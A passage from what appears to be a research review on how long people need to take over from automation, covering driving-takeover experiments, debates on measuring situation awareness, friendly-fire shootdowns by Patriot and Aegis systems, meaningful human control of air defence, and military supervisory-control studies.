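After a clip ended, participants took another 2.06 seconds on average to choose. This includes time spent finding and selecting an answer on the screen as well as thinking. It leaves out the time a driver would need to take hold of the wheel.

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 57 metres in 2.06 seconds. The stationary car was about 20 metres away when the clip ended, so in a real car the average participant would have hit it before answering.

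Watching for longer made people choose faster only when there was no hazard. When there was a hazard, people who had watched for nine seconds took about as long to choose as those who had watched for three. This fits the explanation that the decisive information arrived late.

People therefore need a decision window longer than their viewing time. This window is the time between a machine's recommendation and the last moment a person can approve or stop the action. Someone who needs seven seconds to view the scene would need a window of about nine seconds just to choose.

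But people can start choosing while they are still viewing. In the second part of the experiment, participants watched 14 of the clips again and could stop each one as soon as they had decided how to take over. They often stopped the clips early, especially the longer ones, and then picked their answer faster than in the first part. Lu and colleagues suggest that practice made them faster. Many had also decided before the answers appeared, so they spent less of the remaining time deciding.

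### Awareness or memory?

The rebuilding task is a freeze-and-ask test, like SAGAT, so the objection about memory applies to it too. What people can remember and put into words may differ from what they knew while acting. In the 2020 experiment, participants could spend up to five seconds choosing and ten seconds rating the danger before rebuilding the scene. Gugerty found in 1998 that people forgot information about cars during the 14 seconds they took to report it. Some participants who chose correctly but left out the blocking car may have forgotten it.

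*Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) lists six objections to freeze-and-ask tests, starting with memory loss. (De Winter also worked on both clip experiments.) Another objection is that people do many things, such as changing gear, without conscious attention and may not be able to report the knowledge they used. The tests also remove the displays that people rely on. In one planning experiment, SAGAT scores fell as participants' communication equipment improved, apparently because they no longer had to remember what the equipment showed them. An operator who knows where to find a target's speed on a screen could fail a memory test and still make a good decision.

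De Winter and colleagues compared a memory test of situation awareness with a measure based on eye tracking in an experiment with 86 students. The students watched six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank, and they drew where the pointers had been. Their scores on this memory test correlated at only 0.20 with the number of crossings they caught. The eye-tracking measure, the share of crossings at which they were looking at the right dial, correlated at 0.78 with the number caught.

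The comparison favours eye tracking more than it should. People are unlikely to catch a crossing if they are not looking at the dial, so the eye-tracking score measures part of the task. The pointers also moved at random, which gave people little reason to remember them. On average, the students placed 58% of the pointers on the correct side of the line, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With 42 pointers per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and the actual figure was 8.6. Most of the variation in memory scores was therefore noise, which can't predict performance.

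Endsley, who developed SAGAT, has argued that pausing the task and taking time over the questions have only minor effects on people's answers. In a later review, Endsley found that none of 11 studies had detected that SAGAT worsened performance or workload. In 85.5% of 152 studies, the test also detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected.

The dispute is not settled. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 overview of 14 systematic reviews, concludes that SAGAT has the strongest evidence of validity of any awareness measure. All of that evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews, although they cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. The overview also warns against treating good performance as proof of good awareness.

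### How strong is the link across studies?

Defenders of freeze-and-ask tests also point to studies in which the scores predict performance. De Winter and colleagues list several, with correlations of 0.41 for pilots handling simulated emergencies and 0.44 for drivers avoiding crashes in Gugerty's 1997 experiment. They also list studies that found no significant link, including one of a missile-control task with 42 participants. Selected examples can support either side, so the averages across studies matter more.

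| Analysis | Results included | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Endsley | Only significant or nearly significant ones | 0.46 |
| Bakdash and colleagues (2020) | All 241 reported in 38 of the same papers | 0.29 |
| Bakdash and colleagues (2021) | 678 from 77 papers | 0.26 |

Endsley reported averages of 0.459 for SAGAT, 0.411 for a method that asks questions while the task continues, and 0.533 for questions asked at the end of a trial. Endsley left out non-significant results, arguing that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance.

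In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) show why including only significant or nearly significant correlations inflates the average. The typical paper had 24 participants. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, or 0.27 to come close, so the average of those included will look substantial even if the true correlation is small. When they put the excluded results back, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

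Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that a typical paper, with 24 participants and three correlations, would have a 79% chance of getting full marks if the true correlation were 0.29. Most papers could therefore appear to confirm a strong link even if the link were only moderate.

Endsley's premise is reasonable, since knowing how many cars are behind you shouldn't help you avoid one in front. But researchers have to decide which knowledge is relevant before they see the results, because otherwise no evidence could count against the theory.

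Even 0.29 may be too high, because fourteen of the papers left out a total of 139 further results or mentioned them only as non-significant, so Bakdash and colleagues could not include them. But unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. If the awareness and performance measures each had a reliability of 0.6 (where 1 means no random error), an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of 0.26 / 0.6, or 0.43. The 0.6 is only an example, but *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports little good evidence that awareness tests are reliable.

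Results also vary widely around the averages. In the 2021 analysis, the plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness might predict performance well in one task and not at all in another. Bakdash and colleagues conclude that measures that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covers 87 studies and describes the association with performance as moderate and positive.

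### What else good decisions depend on

A correlation between awareness and performance doesn't show that one causes the other. Quick learners with good memories may do well on both the awareness test and the task. In a study of 89 people that de Winter and colleagues cite, adding SAGAT scores to ordinary psychological tests did not improve predictions of performance in air traffic control.

How hard people find a situation may also matter. In the simulator experiment with 57 drivers and a seven-second time budget, Liang and colleagues also measured spare capacity, which is how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the takeover. Their baseline model predicted takeover time from characteristics such as age and driving experience. Adding measures of awareness reduced its typical error by 5.6%, while adding spare capacity instead reduced it by 11.8%. Using both was not reliably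 better than using spare capacity alone. Spare capacity also had a larger overall effect than awareness on takeover quality.

As with the awareness ratings, a smooth takeover may have led drivers to rate their capability higher. The two measures also overlap, because a driver who understands the traffic will usually find it easier to handle. Still, the result suggests that more time might help by making the task less demanding, even when it adds no knowledge.

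Lu and colleagues instead recommend that cars make these decisions automatically where possible, for example with emergency braking or evasive steering, because people chose wrongly in 20% to 25% of the longer clips with a hazard.

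## How does supervising a weapon differ from taking back a car?

A driver taking over has to find out where the other vehicles are and then steer or brake. Someone supervising an air-defence weapon usually gets positions from the radar, and has to judge whether the computer has identified an object correctly. Looking at the screen for longer may not help with that judgement. In 2003 a US missile crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and still shot down a British aircraft. In 1988 the captain of a US warship had more than three and a half minutes and shot down an airliner.

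### Where a Patriot operator can step in

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens in a truck-mounted control station. A battalion command centre coordinates several of these stations, and an Air Force authority above it can grant or refuse permission to fire.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he divides the crew's decisions into four steps.

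| Step | What happens | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The radar detects an object and the computer classifies it | Operator can query the classification | Same |
| Orient | People add outside information and apply the rules of engagement | Operator can conclude that the object is friendly | Same, if there is time |
| Decide | Fire or hold | Nothing fires unless the operator approves | The system fires unless the operator stops it |
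| Act | The missile flies to the target | Operator can abort the missile in flight | Same |

In weapons policy terms, the human is "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode and "on the loop" in automatic mode. The modes differ only at the third step, but that difference changes what happens when an operator is unsure. Hesitating in semi-automatic mode delays the shot and may let a real missile through, while hesitating in automatic mode lets the shot go ahead.

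Hawley mainly criticizes Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. Its designers adapted the logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify an object. In its first guidance, the Army therefore told crews not to use automatic mode.

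That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to direct each step of the interception. Hawley and colleagues report that crews in both Gulf wars ran Patriot in a fully automatic mode against such missiles while operators monitored it.

### A minute to decide about the Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF inquiry, describes what happened to the second one.

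1. The pilot began to descend towards the air base.
2. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery.
3. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. No answer came.
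4. The crew fired in self-defence, and the missile killed both airmen.

Several safeguards had failed before the crew had to make a decision. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider airspace.

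Accounts of how long the crew had to decide range from under ten seconds to about a minute. The RAF inquiry's figure of "about one minute" deserves the most weight because the investigators had witness statements from both countries and shared information with the US Army's investigation. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, reports that three minutes passed between the computer classifying the Tornado and the missile destroying the aircraft. This is compatible with the RAF figure because it also includes the missile's flight.

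A minute is more than eight times the upper end of the three-to-seven-second range. The crew could easily have taken in the symbol, its course and the missing IFF reply in that time, but they had no quick way to find out that the symbol was wrong.

Holding fire would probably have saved the Tornado, though. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The extra time would have helped by bringing new evidence, even if the crew understood the evidence they already had no better. Evidence that arrived late may also explain why watching for longer hardly improved people's choices in Lu and colleagues' 2020 experiment.

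However, the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). If the rules require a crew to fire at a symbol like this one, more time to decide won't necessarily change what they do.

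### The order that launched the missiles

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier after a mission over Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence from Central Command's summary of its inquiry. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself, and each report made the other units more confident.

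Hawley explains how this led to a launch. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they ordered units to put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at the command centre gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, killing White.

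Accounts of the sequence differ. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, says an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it independently. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television investigation that relied on unnamed sources, agrees with Hawley that an order to ready the launchers set off an automated launch. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so nobody can check the exact sequence.

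Hawley's version is the most convincing. He studied the incidents for the Army, and his account can be reconciled with the official summary because the batteries were in automatic mode, so an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire.

On this account, the director made two mistakes. He believed, like everyone around him, that a missile was incoming, and he did not realize what his order would trigger. Had he known what the order would do, the launchers would have stayed on standby while the crews checked whether the missile was real. He lacked knowledge about his own weapon, which he could not have gained by studying the radar picture. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado case, applies a theory in which accidents happen mostly when a controller's idea of a process does not match the process itself, as was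 clearly the case when the director ordered the launchers readied.

The Delft experiments did not test this kind of knowledge, because participants never had to know what their own car would do if they touched a control.

According to Riggs, the soldiers in the battery that fired could have called up data showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked. Riggs also describes a second battery, about 100 miles to the south, whose crew had more time. They too saw the symbol for White's lead aircraft change to a missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

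This is the closest either case comes to a comparison of decision times, and it suggests that extra time can prevent a shootdown if the crew has something useful to check. But it is only one comparison, from anonymous sources, and the crews differed in more than time, since the symbol on the first crew's screen was heading for their own position.

According to the same sources, the battery that had fired saw fifteen missile symbols at once the next day. It had the authority to shoot but had lost contact with the command centre, so its officers had less help than before. They held fire because they no longer trusted the system and now had much better reason to doubt what it showed.

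### More than three minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar with computers that track and identify targets. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat.

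The ship's own system recorded an airliner climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter, and later that it was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought that stress and expectation had led people to fit the data to the attack they feared. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

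The computer showed the correct altitude, and the airliner would have been safer if the crew had believed it, so the problem was not too much trust in a computer. An operator can go wrong either by accepting a false machine classification or by misreading a correct one, and a rule that encourages people to doubt the machine protects only against the first error.

The captain also had less than the full 3 minutes and 40 seconds to spend on the airliner. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and the crew was sending radio warnings that the aircraft did not answer. The investigators counted the shortage of time as a factor. The case shows that several minutes can be too little when a crew is busy and badly informed, but it doesn't show that time makes no difference.

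In a similar accident in December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared as unknown contacts and the crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles. The ship's IFF had malfunctioned, a helicopter landing had reduced its radar coverage, and the radar of an early-warning aircraft had a fault. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the investigation also blamed rushed training.

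The *Gettysburg*'s crew was changing shifts at the time. Someone starting a shift has to catch up on a situation that others have been following, much like a driver after a takeover request.

### How the two tasks compare

The table compares an air-defence operator with a driver taking over from automation. The last column is about the time a person needs, not the time the enemy allows.

| | Driver | Air-defence operator | Operator's time needed |
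|---|---|---|---|
| View | The road itself | Symbols on a screen | Shorter to find an object, longer to check it |
| Number of objects | Usually a few | Sometimes dozens | Longer, unless one object is already marked |
| Main unknown | Position and speed | Identity | Longer |
| Surroundings | Mostly honest | Possibly deceptive | Longer |
| Response | Steer or brake | Approve or veto | Shorter to act, but more to settle beforehand |
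| People involved | One | A crew and its headquarters | Usually longer |
| Before the event | May do something else | Must keep watch for hours | Longer if attention has lapsed |
| Training | Little practice at takeovers | Specialist training | Shorter, if the training covers doubtful cases |
| Reversibility | Can often correct an error | Can abort only until impact | Longer |

These directions rest mostly on case histories and general research on automation. They don't include an estimate in seconds, which would require controlled experiments on military tasks.

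A driver can see a stationary van and watch the gap close, but a Patriot operator sees a symbol that shows the computer's conclusion about an object. The symbol saves the operator from searching the sky, but it looks the same whether the conclusion is right or wrong. To check it, the operator has to call up the object's speed, height and course, as the southern battery did in Riggs's account. According to Hawley, the Army has taught operators how to do this since 2003.

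An operator who has to sort through a crowded screen needs longer than a driver. The Delft clips showed at most six cars. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, according to a Defense Science Board count that Brookings cites. If the computer has already picked out one symbol, the number of other objects matters less, and the operator has to decide whether to believe the computer.

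The ratio of aircraft to missiles makes that harder than it sounds. Suppose the computer recognizes all nine real missiles but also mislabels one sortie in every 10,000 as a missile. That would produce about four false missiles, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would be wrong, even though the computer was right about 99.99% of the aircraft. The actual record was not far off. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, points out that they made up two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units, or 18%. (Many of those sorties probably never came near a Patriot battery, so the error rate for aircraft that did was higher.)

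**Identity.** In the Tornado case, the crew had little doubt about where the aircraft was but needed to know whose it was. They could learn that only from an IFF reply, another unit, a flight plan or a change of course. The time needed to identify a target therefore depends on how quickly information arrives from elsewhere. A minute was not enough for the crew because they had no working link to headquarters, but a few seconds might have been enough if they had had one.

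An enemy may try to deceive the operator by flying decoys or imitating friendly aircraft, which other drivers rarely do. An operator who suspects a trick has to look for evidence that is hard to fake, which takes longer. However, the four shootdowns described here are poor evidence for this, because none of the aircrews was trying to deceive anyone. Hawley attributes the false missile track in the F/A-18 case to electromagnetic interference with the radar. In his account, the interceptor flew towards a ballistic missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found White's jet.

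An operator can approve or veto an attack with a single control, which takes less time than changing lanes. But a driver can gain time by braking, while an operator has fewer intermediate options. Standby was meant to be such an option in 2003, but it failed because the director did not know how it interacted with automatic mode.

A weapon crew can share the work, and a second opinion can catch a mistake. But talking to each other takes time, and the crew's opinions may not be independent. If two stations each misidentify 5% of aircraft for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about the same aircraft only 0.25% of the time. If the same radar fault or flight path misleads them both, that figure could be as high as 5%, and the second report adds confidence without adding information. This seems to have happened in the F/A-18 case. On the *Vincennes*, the captain depended on people who were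 misreading the altitude.

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army laboratory's study, described the operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says there is considerable evidence that people who monitor automation are slower to notice something abnormal and take longer to regain control. Drowsiness among drivers who supervised automation is consistent with this. An alarm can alert the operator, who still has to catch up on the rest of the airspace.

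**Training.** Practice and experience shorten the time drivers need and should do the same for weapon operators, but the kind of practice matters. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. The Army's inquiry criticized Patriot training for "rote drills", which can teach a crew to fire faster without helping it understand the situation any sooner. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) says it takes several years to become merely competent at such a job, and notes that the Army often moved people on before then.

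**Irreversible errors.** A driver who brakes for no reason can speed up again. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, but has very little time to do so. The Army board on the F/A-18 case thought the evidence had been good enough to abort and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Because a mistaken hit is final, an operator should want to be surer than a driver. That takes longer, but the higher standard doesn't give the operator any extra time, and failing to stop a real missile is just as final.

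### Control in name only

A person with the power to stop a weapon may still have no useful control over it. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The crew cannot tell when the computer is wrong, so it approves whatever the computer recommends.

The US military has long required "positive human control" of such systems. In Hawley's experience the requirement had little effect, because nobody had defined it clearly and officials could claim to meet it by having "a warm body" at the controls. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) offers a stricter definition, under which a decision to fire or hold fire must come from conscious problem solving and not from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The definition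 is good but hard to enforce, because an operator presses the same button whether or not they have thought about the target.

International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that decades of added automation in air defence have left operators with control that is often only nominal. They say control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around them, and can question the machine's recommendation.

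The Tornado crew fell short on all three. They had not learned when the computer was likely to raise a false alarm, they were cut off from the wider air picture, and they had been trained to trust the system. More time might have helped them get the wider picture if they had used it to call headquarters, but it would hardly have helped with the other two, which depend on what a crew has learned before the target appears. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case mainly lacked the first. Bode and Watts's account fits the *Vincennes* less well, because the crew there did not defer to the machine at all.

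The batteries that held fire in April 2003 are evidence against the strongest version of the argument. If Riggs's sources are right, officers with the same equipment and much the same training refused to fire at false missiles, once because they had time to check and once because they had learned that the system could be wrong. Human control was weak in these units but not always meaningless. Hawley similarly concludes that crews need to learn from experience when to trust the automation and when to check more closely. He does not oppose automatic modes altogether, because people approving each shot could not keep up with a mass missile attack.

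The Army has since made mistaken launches harder. It replaced the improvised use of standby with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Brookings reports that the Army's manual now allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews can still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. The choice of mode therefore depends on the computer's classification. In 2003 the computer mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, and an aircraft misclassified in the same way could still fall under the rules for missiles. The remaining safeguard is approval from outside the battery. Hawley writes that, as of 2017, the Air Force had to authorize any Patriot shot.

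## What do experiments on military tasks show?

Experiments can, in principle, show what a crew would have done with ten more seconds, which an accident report can't. Researchers have tested people on simulated shooting, flying and drone control. People made mistakes when their information was out of date, when they missed a change on a display, and when several machines needed attention at once. But the researchers rarely varied how long people had to decide, and none of the experiments described here produced a curve of awareness against time like the one for drivers.

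### Telling friends from enemies

Combat identification means telling friendly, enemy and neutral contacts apart before using force. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011), of Canada's defence research agency, tested two aids for foot soldiers. The first is an identify-friend-foe (IFF) device on the rifle. The soldier aims at someone and presses a key, and a light turns blue if the target is a friend. The second, blue-force tracking, shows friendly soldiers as blue dots on a hand-held map.

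The 24 participants were agency staff, students and people from local universities. In a modified video game, they played a soldier guarding a checkpoint. Figures walked into view one at a time, and participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends. Enemies and friends differed in their weapons, uniforms and way of walking, and in whether they were aiming a rifle. People in pilot tests had been very reluctant to shoot, so the researchers told participants that the enemies were planning to attack an orphanage.

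Each participant did the task with no aid, with the rifle light and with the map. They shot more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than without one, and neither aid was measurably better than the other. Bryant and Smith show the average rates only in charts, but their test statistics imply that each aid raised hits on enemies by about 10 percentage points and cut shots at friends by about 8.

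The rifle light was more useful in this task than it would be in the field. The task had no civilians and the light never failed, so an unlit light always meant an enemy. On a real battlefield, it could also mean a civilian or a friend with broken equipment, as with the Tornado.

### Positions ten seconds out of date

In the second experiment, another 24 people used the map in four rounds. The researchers dropped one person's results because of poor performance. In the first and last rounds, the dots showed where friendly soldiers were at that moment. In the two middle rounds, they showed where the soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. The researchers didn't tell participants about the lag in the second round but did in the third.

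The lag made participants much more likely to shoot friends, an increase of roughly 17 percentage points judging by the test statistics. Knowing about the lag made no measurable difference. Hits on enemies stayed above 90% in every round, with no significant change. When the dots were current again in the last round, shots at friends fell back to about their original level, so tiredness can't explain the increase.

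A soldier walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds. A participant who saw a figure approaching and checked the out-of-date map would find no dot there, and could conclude that the figure was an enemy. The lag added about twice as many wrongful shots as the aids had removed in the first experiment. An out-of-date map may therefore be worse than no map, but the second experiment didn't test this because every round included a map.

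A follow-up, *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking* (Bryant, 2013), added civilians to the scene and tested 24 people. Showing current positions helped again, though less than before. A ten-second lag again led to more shots at friends but did not affect shots at civilians. This makes sense if the map showed dots only for soldiers, because the outdated map then gave no false information about civilians.

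In all these experiments, the ten seconds was the age of the information. The lag gave participants no extra time to think, so the results don't show that ten seconds of deliberation is harmful. Taking ten seconds to decide would cause the same problem only if the display stopped updating in the meantime.

Bryant and Smith call their choice of ten seconds somewhat arbitrary, although military exercises had used it as a target for timely updates. They did not analyse response times because they could not tell when a participant had first noticed a figure, so their results give no estimate of how long it takes to identify someone.

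### Changes that supervisors miss

An operator who has looked away has to find out what has changed. Interruptions can slow people down and cause errors, and Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008) point out in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* that these effects can be especially serious in military command, where time is short and lives are at stake. A driver who looks up can often see movement on the road, but a map symbol that jumped to a new place while the operator was looking away may look as if it had always been there.

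*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) measured how often people miss such changes. Sixteen people aged 18 to 26 each supervised a drone and a ground robot in simulated five-minute missions. They identified targets that the drone had found, told the robot what to do when it stopped, and answered radio messages. They also had to press the space bar whenever a symbol moved on the map.

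Participants noticed 35% of the moves that happened while they were working on the drone's targets. When a move coincided with a flashing signal from the robot, they noticed only 13%. Having more targets also made them miss more moves. When there was no flash, they noticed 42% of moves in missions with 10 targets and 28% in missions with 20.

The same people responded quickly to anything that required a response. They identified a target in about 1.5 seconds on average, and in the busier missions they dealt with the robot's stops in about 4 to 6 seconds. As in the driving studies, a fast response did not prove that the person knew what else was going on.

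Extra time after a change doesn't help people notice it if they have no reason to look. One remedy is to give the operator less to do. In the main experiment, another 16 people sometimes had software that identified the drone's targets. They noticed more changes, answered more questions about the situation correctly and reported a lower workload.

Parasuraman and colleagues also report that the software improved change detection more when it came on only for people who had been missing changes. But in the harder missions everyone fell below the threshold, so the software came on for all of them at about the same point as in the comparison condition. That made the two conditions nearly identical, and it is hard to see why one would work better.

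### Army pilots and sudden handoffs

An experiment by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory comes closer to a driver's takeover. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, the pilots did four jobs at once: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on target and balancing fuel tanks. Software estimated how busy they were and could take over a job or hand it back.

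In half the rounds the software did this without asking (a forced handoff), and in the other half it suggested it and let the pilot decide (a voluntary one). In half the rounds of each kind, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the software would act. Each pilot spent ten minutes with each combination. The simulation froze from time to time for SAGAT-style questions, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1.

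| Condition | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No panel, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| No panel, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Panel, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Panel, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Comprehension was 0.20 higher on average with voluntary handoffs. Vogl and colleagues conclude that pilots understand the situation better when they control the handoff. This is plausible, but the choice of questions may have exaggerated the benefit. One question was which jobs had been automated in the previous round, and a pilot who has just made the handoff is more likely to know. Perception scores were slightly lower with voluntary handoffs.

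The findings about the panel are harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues conclude that it increased workload and reduced awareness, and they recommend leaving it out when pilots are busy. But in their table of averages, projection scores were more than twice as high with the panel (0.63) as without it (0.29). Multitasking scores were also better with the panel, which contradicts their claim that it made multitasking less efficient. Comprehension was somewhat lower with the panel, as the researchers say. Until somebody explains these contradictions, the results are a poor basis for deciding how much an automated system should tell its operator.

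The researchers did not vary how much notice the pilots had before a handoff. They also froze the simulation at preset intervals, not at fixed times after a handoff, so the scores can't show how long a pilot takes to regain situation awareness. The method could be adapted to measure this by freezing the simulation 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds after forced handoffs and comparing the scores.

### Twenty seconds to decide whether to shoot

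Another experiment, *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023), set an explicit time limit for a decision to fire. The US Army wants a future fighting vehicle to need no more than two crew members, and the experiment examined how soldiers would respond to orders from a machine. Its 14 participants were five students, five officer cadets and four active-duty soldiers.

Participants saw 54 scenes on a tablet, with targets such as armed robots and drones. In each scene, a person, a small humanoid robot or a computer voice told them what to do. The researchers warned participants that the orders might be wrong and told them to judge for themselves. Participants had 20 seconds to fire with a mouse click or hold fire.

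Everyone finished within 20 seconds. They identified 98% to 100% of the targets correctly and made the right decision about shooting 93% to 97% of the time. Some soldiers said they had recognized a target they should not shoot, but shot it anyway. More viewing time would not have corrected those mistakes, because these soldiers already knew they should not shoot.

The experiment doesn't show whether a limit shorter than 20 seconds would be enough. Camacho and colleagues used the same limit throughout, and a computer fault mixed up which response times belonged to which set of scenes. Most of the students ignored the orders, but the soldiers and cadets waited for the whole order before firing, so their response times would have depended partly on how long the speaker took.

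Participants rated their own situation awareness lower with the computer voice than with the robot. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 14 participants and the result only just met the usual threshold for significance. Camacho and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which speaker caused the highest workload.

### How delays build up when one person supervises several drones

The experiments so far involved one or two machines. When a person supervises more, a machine may have to wait before the person starts looking at its problem. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) divides a drone's waiting time into three parts: the time the operator spends working on its problem, the time the operator is busy with another drone, and the time before the operator notices that it needs help.

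In an invented example, three drones send requests within four seconds of each other for permission to attack. The operator needs ten seconds for each decision, and each request expires after 15 seconds.

| Drone | Asks at | Operator starts | Operator decides | Request expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 s | 0 s | 10 s | 15 s |
| B | 2 s | 10 s | 20 s | 17 s |
| C | 4 s | 20 s | 30 s | 19 s |

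Fifteen seconds is long enough for the operator to make the first decision but not the other two. The request from drone C expires before the operator has looked at it, and answering it in time would have required a 26-second window. Drones B and C miss their chance to attack if they must wait for approval, but they attack before the operator has decided if they are set to attack unless stopped.

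Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that operators should not spend more than 70% of their time dealing with such requests. A standard formula for queues shows why. Suppose that requests arrive at random and that the time needed for each varies widely around an average of ten seconds. The average wait before the operator starts is then:

```
wait = 10 s × busy share / (1 − busy share)
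```

The wait is 10 seconds if the operator is busy half the time, 23 seconds at 70% and 90 seconds at 90%. With only a few drones, the waits would be shorter because a waiting drone makes no new requests. They would still grow faster than the workload.

The same reasoning limits how many drones one person can supervise. Earlier researchers had estimated this number from how long a drone can manage alone (the neglect time) and how long each intervention takes. Mitchell and colleagues add the other two kinds of waiting:

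```
drones = neglect time / (intervention + wait in queue + unnoticed wait) + 1
```

If a drone can manage alone for 90 seconds and an intervention takes 30, the original formula predicts that one operator can control four drones. If each drone also waits 10 seconds in the queue and 20 seconds before the operator notices it needs help, the prediction falls to 2.5. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, likewise argue that such predictions have to include the sources of waiting, because long waits could make the whole system fail.

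### Most of the waiting went unnoticed

Mitchell and colleagues measured these waits with 12 people, nine of whom were Air Force officers or officer cadets. Each person supervised four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. The drones had to destroy a list of targets on schedule, and the plan changed 7 times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one.

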